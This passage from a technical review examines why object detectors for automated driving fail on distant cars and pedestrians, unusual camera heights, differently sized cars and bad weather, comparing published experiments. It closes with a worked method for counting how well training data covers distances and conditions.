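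Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026), in *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*, build their filters from mathematical functions that they can widen or narrow exactly, and share the weights across six scale channels. They trained on photographs of animals and vehicles at one size and tested from half to double that size. Two of three variants lost no accuracy at double size. At half size, accuracy was 9 to 11.5 percentage points lower, probably because fine detail had disappeared, though the padding around the smaller images may also have contributed. The half-size result is the relevant one for distant cars, which appear smaller in the image. They classify whole images and only outline how to extend the method to detecting several objects in a scene.

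These results are good evidence that object sizes missing from the training data cause much of the failure in standard networks, because changing the network's structure removes most of the failure without adding any data. They don't yet show that a driving detector built this way would find cars at twice its training distance.

### Depth estimates outside the training range

A camera-based 3D detector places a distant car according to the cues its network uses. In *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) pasted cars into street scenes to test MonoDepth, a depth network trained on KITTI. The estimated distance changed when they moved a car up or down in the image at constant size, but hardly changed when they altered only the car's size. The network was mainly using the height in the image at which the car touches the road.

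On a flat road, that contact point lies

y = f × c / d

pixels below the horizon, where c is the height of the camera above the road. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a camera 1.5 m up, y is 75 pixels at 40 m, 43 at 70 m and 27 at 111 m. This cue works well as long as the road is flat and the camera keeps its angle. If the camera tilts by half a degree, everything in the image moves by 17 pixels. A network that doesn't correct for this places a car that is 70 m away at 50 m or at 118 m, depending on the direction of the tilt. Braking tips the nose of the vehicle down, which moves the car ahead up in the image and makes it seem farther away. Van Dijk and de Croon found that MonoDepth corrected only part of a change in camera angle. It also failed to detect some unfamiliar objects, such as a fridge, until they added a shadow underneath.

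Even with a steady camera, the network has to extrapolate the relation between cue and distance beyond its training examples. Most networks consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network built from these units computes a function made of straight pieces. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved for a simplified model of training that the output of a two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line along any direction leading away from the origin. In their experiments, networks accurately fitted curves such as a parabola or a cosine within the training range but made large errors outside it. They extrapolated correctly when the true relation was linear and the training data covered enough directions.

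For a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and the same lens, distance is inversely proportional to height in the image, d = 3,400 / h, where d is in metres and h is in pixels. Suppose a network has learned this curve perfectly between 10 and 40 m (340 to 85 pixels) and continues it beyond 40 m as a straight line with the slope it has at that point. It would estimate 60 m for a pedestrian who is 80 m away, and 72 m for one who is 200 m away. Its estimate could not exceed 80 m, the value at a height of zero pixels.

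Placing objects too near can be dangerous because it also distorts the speed estimate. As the vehicle drives from 200 m to 80 m from a stationary pedestrian, the estimated distance shrinks by only 12 m, so the pedestrian seems to approach at a tenth of the true speed. A tracker that relies on these estimates would classify the pedestrian as an object travelling ahead of the vehicle at 90% of the vehicle's speed, and the planner might not brake.

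The example assumes a straight line. The theorem does not guarantee one here, because it concerns inputs that grow without limit, while the pedestrian's height shrinks towards zero, and a real detector works from a whole image instead of a single height. For a real detector too, training does not determine how the curve continues beyond the training data. Xu's team recommends building known nonlinear relations into the network or its inputs. Here, the network could output 1/d, which equals h / 3,400. This is a straight line in h, so extending it would give the right answer, though a small error in 1/d would still become a large error in d at long range.

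### Depth bins and grids

Some detectors cannot report a distant object at its true distance. *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (Philion and Fidler, 2020) divides distance into 41 steps between 4 and 45 m. For each small patch of the camera image, the network spreads a total probability of 1 over those steps, then uses the probabilities to place the patch's features on an overhead map of the surroundings. If a patch shows a car 70 m away, the network still places its features between 4 and 45 m. The detector may miss the car because its features are spread thinly over many steps, or it may report the car at a distance where the road is empty.

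Grids for lidar data impose a similar limit. *3D Object Detection from LiDAR Data using Distance Dependent Feature Extraction*, by Engels, Aranjuelo and colleagues, turns the point cloud into a top-down image that covers 70 m ahead and 35 m to each side in 10 cm cells. The software discards every point outside this area before the network runs. At 130 km/h, the required range is 111 m, so even with a perfect lidar this detector would miss objects in the last 41 m.

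A range limit set in the configuration file makes recall fall to zero at a fixed distance, whatever the weather or the type of object, and can be found by reading the file. Developers keep grids small because the computation needed grows with the grid's area. Engels's grid has 490,000 cells, and one covering 200 × 200 m at the same resolution would have 4 million. Raising the limit in the file removes the cut-off, but the model must then detect objects at distances it was not trained on. When Gupta's team extended the range of their detectors to 80 m, they used the longer range in both training and evaluation.

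### Lidar features learned on dense points

In a top-down lidar image, a car covers the same number of cells at every distance. The problem of size therefore does not arise in the way it does for a camera. What changes is how the points fill the car's outline. Engels and colleagues compared four cars at different distances:

| Distance | Points on the car | Horizontal spacing | Vertical spacing |
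|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 m | 1,797 | 2 cm | 4 cm |
| 16.0 m | 627 | 5 cm | 9 cm |
| 24.4 m | 226 | 8 cm | 13 cm |
| 43.0 m | 25 | 13 cm | 22 cm |

With 10 cm cells, almost every cell along a visible side of a nearby car contains at least one point, so the points form a solid line. Somewhere past 30 m, the horizontal spacing between points exceeds the width of a cell and gaps appear in the line. A filter that learned to respond to solid edges responds more weakly to a row of separate dots.

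To find out how much this matters, Engels and colleagues trained one network on cars near the sensor and another on cars farther away, with the division at 25 to 30 m, and compared the pair with a single network trained on cars at all distances. For cars between 35 and 70 m away in KITTI's moderate category, the pair raised AP from 60.9% to 75.1% at an IoU threshold of 0.5, but only from 43.7% to 46.5% at a threshold of 0.7. The far network thus found many more cars but often placed their boxes imprecisely. Detection of near cars also improved slightly.

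This suggests that features suited to dense points are not the best ones for sparse points, even in a network trained on both. A network trained only on dense points would presumably do worse on sparse ones. Two networks have twice as many parameters as one, so the comparison is not entirely fair, but extra capacity alone is unlikely to explain why the gain is so much larger at long range.

In Gupta's tests, sparse points reduced a lidar detector's accuracy more than small images reduced a camera detector's. On nuScenes scenes with reliable distant labels, the lidar detector's AP for cars dropped from 94.9% within 50 m to 28.5% between 50 and 80 m, while the camera detector's dropped from 72.1% to 45.9%. Gupta's team allowed larger position errors at longer distances and left out cars without any lidar points. Both detectors had trained on data out to 80 m, so lost information probably caused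 much of the lidar detector's drop.

### High confidence far from the training data

A detector that reported low confidence whenever it met an unfamiliar distance would be much easier to use safely. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019), in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away From the Training Data*, showed that nothing in a standard network guarantees this. They considered classifiers made of ReLUs and other piecewise linear operations, which end in a softmax, the function that turns raw class scores into probabilities. Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing factor α. Under a mild condition on the weights,

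max over k of pₖ(αx) → 1 as α → ∞,

where pₖ is the probability that the network assigns to class k.

The proof uses the straight pieces described above. Once the input is far enough out, it stays within one piece, and each raw score grows in proportion to α at its own rate. Suppose there are only two classes, with scores 2α and 1.5α. The scores differ by α/2, so the softmax gives the first class a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−α/2)), which is 73% at α = 2 and 99.3% at α = 10. The network's confidence approaches 100% even though the input resembles nothing in the training data. The result holds for all such networks, however they were trained.

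The theorem does not show that a detector will be confident about a car at 100 m. Pixel values have a maximum, so α cannot grow without limit in a camera image, and moving a car farther away makes it smaller in the image rather than multiplying its pixel values. Lidar detectors come a little closer to the theorem's setting, because many of them take each point's coordinates as input, and these grow with distance. But the theorem describes what happens as α goes to infinity, which doesn't establish what happens at 200 m. It also doesn't cover the many recent networks that contain operations that are not piecewise linear.

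The theorem also does not determine which class gets the high probability. In a detector it may well be background, in which case the detector outputs no box and there is no low score to serve as a warning. Hein and colleagues rule out the general assumption that confidence must fall as inputs become less familiar. Anyone who wants to rely on a detector's confidence at long range needs to measure it at that range.

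Engels and colleagues found that their far network gave its cars scores that were too high relative to those of the near network. They attributed this to the far network having never been trained on near cars. Because a score of 0.9 from one network did not mean the same as 0.9 from the other, they could not rank the boxes of both networks in one list. Instead, they computed an AP for each half of the range and averaged the two.

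### Feature pyramids, resizing and pretraining

Jansson and Lindeberg's standard network had none of the tools engineers have used for years to handle objects of different sizes. A modern detector normally has a feature pyramid, trains on resized images and starts from a network pretrained on a very large image collection. A reader could reasonably object that such a detector should cope with distant cars much better than a small network copes with small digits.

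A feature pyramid takes outputs from several depths of the network and uses the high-resolution ones to detect small objects and the low-resolution ones to detect large objects. This works well for sizes that occur in training. But the levels pass through different layers with different weights, so what one level has learned about large cars does not automatically transfer to the level for small ones. Jansson and Lindeberg argue that pyramids and similar methods lack the structure needed to be truly independent of size. Their FovConc network is evidence for this, since it failed on small digits even though it had suitable channels for them. The resolution of the finest level is also a practical limit. If that level has one position every eight pixels, a pedestrian at 200 m, 17 pixels high and about 7 wide, is narrower than the gap between two positions.

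Resizing the training images helps up to a point. Shrinking a frame by half makes a labelled car at 40 m look as small as one at 80 m, and shrinking it to 36% of its size makes the same car look as small as one at 111 m. The digit experiment suggests that the benefit does not extend to objects smaller than those produced this way. Perzanowski and Lindeberg also doubt how effective resizing is over wide ranges.

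Resizing can introduce errors. Unless a 3D detector gets a new distance label or a new focal length for the shrunken frame, it learns a false relation between size and distance. Labels can conflict too. An unlabelled car at 80 m in an original frame counts as background, while a similar-looking car at 40 m in a half-size frame has a label. The model then learns to give both an intermediate score, as it does with patchy labels. A shrunken image also lacks the haze and low contrast of a real distant view. For lidar, the developer has to remove most of a car's points as well as move them outward.

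*Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance* (Kirupakaran, 2026) offers some evidence that pretraining can help at unfamiliar distances. Kirupakaran shrank the input of 20 pretrained image classifiers and found the smallest size at which each kept a set share of its normal accuracy. The more accurate classifiers tolerated more shrinking (r = −0.89 between accuracy and smallest size), and the number of parameters made no further difference. His fitted line gives a smallest size of 0.74 of the original for a classifier with 70% accuracy and 0.61 for one with 80%. This corresponds to an increase in distance from about 1.3 to 1.6 times the original, a modest but useful gain. The classifiers may also have seen many small objects in pretraining, in which case the result reflects broad training data rather than an ability to recognize objects at sizes missing from it.

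Some other pretrained models also handle changes in size poorly. *What DINO saw* (2026) reports that the features of DINOv2 and DINOv3, two widely used pretrained vision models, stay coherent on larger input images, while related models trained without varied sizes fail to separate an animal's head from its body. *CIVET* (2025) found that shrinking objects to a quarter of their size lowered the accuracy of vision-language models in most cases. Jansson and Lindeberg found that their scale-channel networks generalised considerably worse over wide size ranges when they started from pretrained weights than when they were trained from scratch.

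Pretraining on pictures with many small objects is probably the most useful of the three tools for recognising a distant car, because it supplies examples of the right size that the driving data lacks. But it doesn't supply depth labels for the vehicle's camera or enlarge a 70 m grid. If distant cars count as background in the driving data, further training can teach even a well-pretrained network to score them near zero.

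## What happens when distant or unfamiliar examples are left out of training

The most direct way to measure the effect of missing labels is to train a detector twice, with and without labels for distant cars, and test both versions on the same distant cars. Yang and colleagues did this with six camera-based 3D detectors on KITTI, and the drop in mAP from 32.6% to 3.3% mentioned earlier comes from their experiment. The full results show how easily a developer could overlook such a drop and help identify its cause.

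### Removing the labels beyond 40 m

KITTI has 3D labels out to about 80 m. Yang's team trained the second version of each detector without the 3D boxes of any cars beyond 40 m. They kept the 2D boxes of those cars and did not change the images. They also kept all the 3D labels in the test data, so they could score both versions at every distance.

When the training data stopped at 40 m, the score of FCOS3D, a detector that estimates distance directly from image features, fell from 38.2 to 4.9 for objects beyond that distance. Its overall score fell by only about an eighth, from 48.0 to 42.1. Its score within 40 m rose from 49.9 to 50.5, so a developer whose test data also stopped at 40 m would see a slight improvement.

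| Detector | Overall | Within 40 m | Beyond 40 m | Share of distant score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 48.0 → 42.1 | 49.9 → 50.5 | 38.2 → 4.9 | 13% |
| ImVoxelNet | 44.8 → 40.3 | 48.1 → 48.6 | 26.2 → 4.4 | 17% |
| MonoFlex | 55.5 → 50.1 | 57.7 → 59.3 | 40.6 → 8.4 | 21% |
| CaDDN | 51.1 → 48.9 | 57.8 → 58.5 | 19.3 → 5.5 | 28% |
| DID-M3D | 56.1 → 52.5 | 58.5 → 58.9 | 38.9 → 24.2 | 62% |
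| GUPNet | 49.3 → 46.8 | 54.0 → 54.0 | 26.7 → 17.6 | 66% |

*Scores in % for cars on KITTI, with → without 3D labels beyond 40 m in the training data, from Yang and colleagues.*

Five of the six detectors got slightly better at detecting near cars when they trained without labels for distant cars. The gains are small enough to be due to chance, but they may also be real, because a model that doesn't have to fit distant cars can fit near ones more closely.

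On KITTI, FCOS3D's overall score behaves roughly like a weighted average in which cars beyond 40 m count for 16 to 18%. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Cityscapes3D, which has labelled cars more than 250 m away. The overall score fell from 54.2 to 27.9, while the score within 40 m fell only from 60.4 to 59.2.

### A score with more tolerance at long range

These numbers are long-range detection scores (LDS), a measure that Yang's team designed for the purpose. It can be written as

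LDS = ½ × (mAP + recall × Q).

For the mAP, a box counts as correct if the error in its centre is within a set percentage of the object's distance from the vehicle. Yang's team used tolerances of 2.5, 5, 10 and 20% and averaged the results. These tolerances are 1, 2, 4 and 8 m for a car at 40 m, and 1.75, 3.5, 7 and 14 m for a car at 70 m.

Q measures how accurate the correct boxes are, meaning those within the 10% tolerance. Each of these boxes gets a mark between 0 and 1 for position, size and heading, and Q is the average of these marks. For example, a position error of 5% of the distance gives a position mark of 0.5. Multiplying Q by recall stops a detector from getting a high score by finding one car very accurately and missing the rest.

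A fixed tolerance would have made the comparison almost useless, because removing labels cannot lower scores much when they are already close to zero. With the usual fixed IoU threshold, DID-M3D has an mAP of 0.43% beyond 40 m, compared with 36.7% under the relative tolerance.

Because LDS tolerates large distance errors, a good score is weak evidence of safety. A box 14 m too far away can still count as correct for a car at 70 m, and braking 14 m late on a dry road with no spare stopping distance means hitting the car at 50 km/h. But the tolerance strengthens the evidence about missing labels, because FCOS3D failed beyond 40 m despite it.

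### Why distance alone does not explain the drop

Both versions of a detector have the same architecture, were trained on the same images from the same camera, and had to find the same cars in the test. The version trained with distant labels therefore shows what the detector can achieve at these distances. Without those labels, FCOS3D scored 45.6 points lower beyond 40 m than within 40 m. With them, the gap was 11.7 points, about a quarter as large. This remaining gap understates how much harder distant cars are to detect, because the score tolerates larger errors for them.

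Results from other datasets show that the failure begins where the labels end. On nuScenes, Yang and colleagues again removed the 3D labels beyond 40 m, and FCOS3D's score between 40 and 51.2 m fell from 16.4 to 1.8. On Waymo, they removed labels only beyond 50 m. The score for vehicles stayed at 16 between 30 and 50 m but fell from 12.5 to 2.8 beyond 50 m, and the score for pedestrians beyond 50 m fell from 46.6 to 6.0. Because the point of failure moved with the limit of the labels, distance itself does not explain the drop.

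Waymo's own metric gives the same picture as the LDS. Average precision for vehicles beyond 50 m fell from 43.1% to 5.7%.

Yang's team also tested BEVFormer-S, which builds an overhead map of the surroundings from several cameras. The standard version covers only 51.2 m in each direction, so they extended the map to 76.8 m. When trained with distant labels, the extended version scored 14.4 beyond 51.2 m. Without them, it scored 0.0 at that range but slightly higher within 40 m (38.0 versus 37.4).

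The results of Yang's own method are further evidence that the images contained enough information. The method learns from near cars how an object's size in the image relates to its distance, and it brought FCOS3D's score beyond 40 m on KITTI back to 36.2 without any distant 3D labels.

All the detectors in this experiment use cameras. Removing distant labels might reduce a lidar detector's performance less, because it does not have to infer distance from a car's appearance.

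### Missed cars or misplaced boxes

Yang and colleagues do not say whether the detectors' loss functions treated the cars without 3D labels as background or skipped them. The detectors may therefore have learned to ignore distant cars, or they may only have lacked training in estimating long distances.

FCOS3D and the extended BEVFormer-S scored exactly zero beyond 51.2 m on nuScenes. A detector could get that score by outputting no boxes at all, or by finding the cars and misjudging their distance. Suppose a detector finds every distant car but never reports a distance above 40 m. For a car 45 m away, its error is 11%, which only the widest tolerance allows. Beyond 50 m the error exceeds 20%, so every box counts as wrong and the detector scores zero.

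Another of Yang's experiments shows that misplaced boxes are at least part of the problem. The team gave a detector called FastRCNN3D the true 2D boxes of distant cars during the test, so it could not miss the cars and only had to work out their 3D boxes. Leaving distant 3D labels out of training raised its average position error from 9% to 34% of the distance, but barely changed its errors in size and heading. A 34% error, such as placing a car at 40 m when it is 61 m away, is large enough to fail every tolerance in the LDS.

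Some detectors probably also miss distant cars. In an example frame from the paper, DID-M3D outputs no box for two cars that Yang's method places at 68 m and 71 m.

A box placed too near may only make the vehicle brake early. But if the detector does not detect a stopped car until it is 40 m away, a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h on a dry road hits the car at about 73 km/h.

### Why some detectors lose less than others

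GUPNet and DID-M3D kept more than 60% of their scores on distant objects, while the other four detectors kept less than 30%. Yang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

One likely reason is the way GUPNet computes distance. It predicts a car's height in metres and its height in the image, puts both into the projection formula d = f × H / h, and adds a learned correction. A car's real height does not change with distance, and the formula holds at any distance. FCOS3D does not have this formula built in, so it has to extrapolate the whole relation between a car's appearance and its distance from near cars.

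MonoFlex does not fit this explanation well, because its score fell from 40.6 to 8.4 even though it also uses projection for some of its distance estimates. It uses learned weights to combine these estimates with a direct one, and weights that suit near cars may be wrong for distant ones. The FovConc network failed on small digits for a similar reason.

The software may also have contributed. Yang's team trained each detector with its official settings, which may differ in how they treat a car that has a 2D label but no 3D label. Finding the cause would require changing one of these factors at a time.

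Developers cannot tell from an ordinary test which detector will work best at distances missing from its training data. When trained with distant labels, MonoFlex had the highest score beyond 40 m, well ahead of GUPNet's 26.7. Without those labels, GUPNet scored twice as high as MonoFlex. But GUPNet's score beyond 40 m still fell by a third, so a developer who chose it would need to test it at long range.

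### Long-range labels do not guarantee long-range detection

The models tested in TruckDrive had distant objects in their training data, although their results look like the same failure. Ghilotti and colleagues trained every 3D detector on about 140,000 labelled frames from the dataset, then scored it in three distance bands.

| Detector | Sensors | 0–50 m | 50–150 m | 150–250 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
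| Far3D | cameras | 35.54% | 11.07% | 0.33% |
| TransFusion-L | lidar | 30.12% | 22.25% | 22.25% |
| BEVFusion | lidar and cameras | 32.32% | 22.77% | 22.69% |

*mAP on TruckDrive, from Ghilotti and colleagues.*

The drops in performance beyond 150 m mainly reflect how difficult distant objects are for these sensors and how poorly these architectures handle them. Ghilotti and colleagues conclude that current models "do not generalize" beyond 150 m, which is misleading because it implies that those distances were absent from training.

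The architecture clearly matters for Far3D, which sorts distances into 50 bins. Ghilotti's team had to stretch those bins to cover 250 m instead of 100 m because adding more would have needed too much memory, so the average bin grew from 2 m to 5 m. The team also points to a labelling problem. Objects remain visible in the images up to about 1 km away, but the training used 3D labels only within 250 m, so a car at 240 m had a label while a very similar one at 260 m had none. This is a milder version of what Yang's team did on purpose, and Ghilotti's team did not measure how much the missing labels contributed.

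For BEVFusion, the researchers widened the depth bins from 0.5 m to 2.5 m, doubled the size of the grid cells from 7.5 cm to 15 cm, and shrank the camera images from 3,848 × 2,168 pixels to 704 × 256. Through the truck's medium lens, a car 1.5 m high at 200 m is 25 pixels high in the original image but only about 5 in the smaller one. That probably explains why adding cameras to the lidar raised the mAP between 150 and 250 m by less than half a point.

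The two detectors with lidar lost between a quarter and a third of their mAP from the nearest band to the farthest, and almost all of the loss occurred before 150 m. Seven long-range lidars and many distant labels were evidently enough to prevent a collapse in accuracy. Palladin, Brucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Self-Supervised Sparse Sensor Fusion for Long Range Perception* that a more efficient way of combining camera and lidar data improved detection mAP by 26.6% over existing methods at distances up to 250 m, which suggests that architecture accounts for part of the remaining loss.

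The 2D detectors' results are consistent with this. DETR and DINO received images of the same size, but DETR's score fell from 41.2% in the nearest band to 8.9% in the 150–250 m band, while DINO's fell only from 63.9% to 43.2%. A plausible reason is that DINO uses image features at five resolutions.

Ghilotti's team assigned objects to the 2D distance bands by height in the image instead of measured distance. An object 56 to 93 pixels high counts as being 150 to 250 m away, which is about right for a car, but a road cone 1 m high and 100 m away also falls into this band. Comparisons between the 2D and 3D results at the same nominal distance are therefore approximate.

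### A model used beyond its training range

Ghilotti's team also ran one experiment that comes closer to testing an unseen range. It used 4DMOS, a model that marks each lidar point as moving or stationary. 4DMOS does not output boxes, but it has to recognise vehicles from the same sparse points as a lidar detector. The team tested a publicly available version trained on KITTI, where useful data ends at about 70 m, and then trained the model again on TruckDrive.

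Ghilotti and colleagues scored both versions by IoU, here the overlap between the points the model marked as moving and the points that were moving. Within 50 m, the KITTI version had an IoU of 18.5% and the retrained version 32.1%. Between 150 and 250 m, the figures were 0.4% and 5.6%. The researchers observed that the KITTI version rarely found moving objects more than 50 m away.

KITTI and TruckDrive also differ in their sensors and roads. KITTI comes from one rotating lidar on a car, and TruckDrive from several lidars of another type on a truck, mostly on motorways. The results within 50 m give a rough idea of how much these differences matter, because both training sets cover those distances. Retraining multiplied the IoU there by 1.7. If the new sensors and roads had the same effect at long range, the KITTI version would have reached about 3% between 150 and 250 m. It reached 0.4%,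 so the unfamiliar distance probably lowered the IoU further.

This is weaker evidence than Yang's comparison, because a change of lidar could matter more at long range, where each object returns only a few points. Training on the right distances helped, but the retrained version still reached only 5.6%, which is too low to be usable at that range.

### A camera at a different height

A detector can fail in similar ways at distances that are common in its training data if other conditions are missing from that data. For example, manufacturers may want to use a detector trained on passenger-car data in a truck, where the camera sits higher, or in a small delivery robot, where it sits lower. In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of changing the camera height in CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained GUP Net, which Yang's team calls GUPNet, with the camera at car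 height, then tested it with the camera 0.70 m lower and 0.76 m higher.

Average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.7 fell from 53.8% with the camera at its original height to 9.5% with the lower camera and 7.2% with the higher one. A camera 0.76 m higher still has a clear view of the cars ahead, so lost information cannot explain the drop.

The vertical position of a car in the image is a more likely explanation. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a camera 1.5 m above the road, a car 40 m away touches the road 75 pixels below the horizon. Raising the camera by 0.76 m moves that point to 113 pixels below the horizon, and a network that relied on this cue alone would place the car at 27 m. Kumar and colleagues proved that a simplified detector, which estimates distance as a linear function of vertical position, underestimates distance when the camera is raised and overestimates it when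 the camera is lowered.

GUP Net's errors were in the predicted direction but much smaller. On average it placed cars 0.63 m too near with the higher camera and 0.53 m too far with the lower one, so it must also use other cues. Errors of this size are still enough to ruin the score. For a 4.5 m car and a box with the right size and heading, the IoU drops below 0.7 once the box is 0.79 m too near or too far. An average error of 0.63 m leaves a margin of 0.16 m for other errors.

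Kumar's team replaced individual predictions with the true values to find out which errors mattered most. With the higher camera, the true depth raised AP from 7.2% to 39.0%. The true sideways position raised it only to 12.7%, and the true box dimensions made no difference. The complete true position raised AP to 80.7%.

The collapse looks less severe at an IoU threshold of 0.5, where AP fell from 76.5% to about 41% at both new heights. The collapse also somewhat overstates the danger. A vehicle that brakes half a metre late on a dry road, with no spare stopping distance, hits the car ahead at about 10 km/h, which is bad but much less dangerous than failing to detect the car. However, errors on individual cars can be much larger than the average.

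GUP Net kept two thirds of its score at unfamiliar distances in Yang's experiment, more than any other detector tested, but it still performed poorly with an unfamiliar camera height. The datasets and scores differ too much to compare the two losses directly. Even so, a developer can't assume that a detector that tolerates one kind of unfamiliar input will tolerate another.

### Cars of a different size

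An early study, *Train in Germany, Test in the USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), showed that 3D detectors lost much of their accuracy when they moved from one country's dataset to another's, and that the main obstacle was the difference in car size.

Size has such a large effect because even a perfectly centred box can fall below the IoU threshold if its dimensions are wrong. According to Ghilotti and colleagues, passenger cars in TruckDrive, which comes from American roads, average about 4.8 × 1.9 × 1.7 m. A detector trained on smaller cars might output boxes of 3.9 × 1.6 × 1.5 m. Centred perfectly on an average TruckDrive car, such a box fills only 60% of the car's volume, so the IoU is 0.60, too low for a threshold of 0.7.

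A camera-based detector needs a car's size to estimate its distance, so an error in size can put the car in the wrong place. For a planner, this is more serious than a box that is slightly too small but in the right place. If the detector assumes a height of 1.5 m and the car is 1.7 m high, it underestimates the distance by 12%, so a car 70 m away appears to be 62 m away. A car smaller than expected would appear farther away than it is, and the vehicle would brake too late. Since the error is a fixed percentage of the distance, it is largest in metres at long range.

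### Rain, fog and darkness

Weather is harder to study in this way because rain and fog hide part of the scene and also make it look unfamiliar. In *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024) used cut-outs from a driving dataset, each showing a single object, to train image networks to name the object and draw a 2D box around it. They then tested the networks on cut-outs with simulated rain and fog, and on others from datasets with different cameras and real bad weather.

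In heavy simulated rain, classification accuracy could fall below 80%, and the average error in the box coordinates could exceed 10 pixels. Heavy rain affected classification more than box position, while heavy fog affected box position more. A test that only measures classification accuracy could therefore miss much of the error that fog causes. ConvNeXt-Tiny, the most recent of the three networks, performed better in these conditions than ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0.

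These results don't show how many objects a vehicle's detector would miss in rain, because every cut-out contained an object and the network only had to describe it. They also don't show how much of the error came from information lost in the rain and how much from the lack of rainy training examples. Separating the two would require a second set of networks trained on rainy images, like Yang's detectors trained with distant labels. Simulated weather is also a doubtful substitute for real weather. Diet and colleagues cite earlier research that found little or no correlation between how well models withstand artificial changes to images and how well they withstand natural ones.

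Darkness mainly affects cameras, since lidar provides its own light. In preliminary tests, NHTSA found that 2025 cars had trouble in low light. The tests measured whether the whole car avoided a collision, so it is unclear from them whether the detector's training data lacked night-time examples, the camera was not sensitive enough or the headlights did not reach far enough.

An average score can hide a detector's failures at night as well as at long range. Ghilotti and colleagues recorded 3,285 of TruckDrive's 3,828 sequences by day and 367 at night, and they report detection results by distance but not by light or weather. If night sequences contain as many objects as the others, a detector that worked by day but found nothing at night would lose only about a tenth of its overall recall.

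## Checking which distances and conditions the training data covers

A developer can find many gaps in the training data by counting labels before training a detector. The developer first lists the conditions the vehicle must handle, known as its operational design domain, and divides each into bands. The developer then counts the separate objects in every combination of bands and compares the counts with the distances at which the vehicle has to detect those objects.

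The list of conditions to check should also include distance. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues include distance to the pedestrian among their example conditions, along with time of day and weather, in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*.

The edges of the distance bands should be based on the vehicle's speed. *Domain-centric ADAS datasets*, by Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz, divides distance at 14, 55 and 93 m, the braking distances from 50, 100 and 130 km/h on a dry road. These distances don't include reaction time, and adding half a second moves the edges to 21, 69 and 111 m. A developer may want to divide the bands further, because most objects in a wide band tend to be at its near end. For example, a band from 60 to 120 m can contain thousands of cars but almost none beyond 80 m.

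A count of labelled boxes can overstate how many different objects a dataset contains. If annotators label two frames per second, a parked car that a waiting vehicle films for 20 s gets 40 boxes. These show nearly the same view, so a detector learns far less from them than from one box each of 40 different cars. Most driving datasets give every object an identity number, so the developer can count objects instead of boxes. If the vehicle approaches a car, the developer can reasonably count that car once in each distance band it passes through, because it looks different in each. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists a minimum number of unique objects among the usual requirements for automotive datasets.

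Diviš's team also looked for stretches of recording where almost nothing moves, such as waits at crossroads, by measuring how far the image content shifts between consecutive frames. They flagged 786 images in nuScenes and 895 in Waymo.

### A worked count

Suppose a vehicle will drive at up to 130 km/h and therefore has to detect objects at 118 m, including the time the tracker needs to confirm them. The developer chooses six distance bands of 20 m each, four classes (car, truck, pedestrian and cyclist), three light levels (day, dusk and night) and two occlusion levels (mostly visible and partly hidden). The number of full combinations is

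6 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 144.

Taking only two conditions at a time, the number of pairs of values is

6×4 + 6×3 + 6×2 + 4×3 + 4×2 + 3×2 = 80.

The table shows part of the count for an invented dataset.

| Distance | Pedestrians, day | Pedestrians, dusk | Pedestrians, night | Cars, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 m | 4,100 | 310 | 420 | 2,900 |
| 20–40 m | 3,600 | 240 | 260 | 2,400 |
| 40–60 m | 1,500 | 90 | 35 | 1,300 |
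| 60–80 m | 480 | 22 | 0 | 620 |
| 80–100 m | 130 | 9 | 0 | 310 |
| 100–120 m | 40 | 4 | 0 | 150 |

*Separate people and cars, both occlusion levels together.*

Every individual value occurs in this dataset, including pedestrians, night scenes and all six distance bands. If the rest of the grid is full, all 80 pairs of values occur as well, since the dataset has pedestrians at night (within 60 m), pedestrians beyond 100 m (by day) and objects beyond 100 m at night (cars). But it has no pedestrians at night beyond 60 m. This leaves six of the 144 combinations empty, one for each pairing of the three far bands with the two occlusion levels.

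A pedestrian on a motorway might be a driver standing next to a broken-down car. If the detector first finds that person at 60 m, a vehicle travelling at 130 km/h on a dry road hits them at 96 km/h.

The counts at dusk are not zero, but four people between 100 and 120 m are too few to teach a detector much. Developers have little official guidance on how many would be enough. Diviš and colleagues point out that the functional safety standards contain no concrete thresholds. (For test data, a developer can calculate the number from the recall that the detector has to prove.)

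Dataset descriptions rarely let an outsider repeat this count, because they usually report each condition separately. For TruckDrive, Ghilotti and colleagues report 367 night sequences and, separately, that about 10% of the data has fog. If fog is as common at night as by day, there are about 37 foggy night sequences of 15 to 25 s each. The number of these that show a pedestrian at long range is unknown and may well be zero.

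### Counting in pixels and lidar points

Measuring the training data's coverage in metres lets the developer compare it with the vehicle's stopping distance. The developer also has to measure coverage in pixels and lidar points, because those are what the network receives.

In images from a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall is 57 pixels high at 60 m. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the same pedestrian is 28 pixels high. A developer who pools recordings from both cameras and groups them only by distance puts both images in the same distance band, even though the pedestrian covers four times as many pixels in the first.

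When software shrinks the images, the difference between coverage by distance and coverage by pixel height can grow. In *MAN TruckScenes* (2024), Fent, Kuttenreich and colleagues present a dataset recorded from a truck, with many long-range labels. They trained a camera-based detector on it to find objects up to 150 m away, using images of 800 × 320 pixels. The lenses have a horizontal field of view of 120°. If the small images keep that full width, their focal length is about 230 pixels, and a car 1.5 m high at 150 m is barely more than 2 pixels high. The data covers cars at this distance, but at this pixel height they give the detector almost nothing to learn from. The detector's mAP over all distances was 2%, though the small images are probably only one of the reasons.

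The number of lidar points on an object also reflects occlusion. In the earlier calculation, the rear of a car at 40 m returned 140 points. If another car hides half of it, 70 points remain, as many as a fully visible car returns at 57 m. The developer should count the points in the input the detector will receive, which may be a single frame. Fent's team drew their boxes on point clouds that merge several measurements, so some labelled objects may have few points or none in any one frame.

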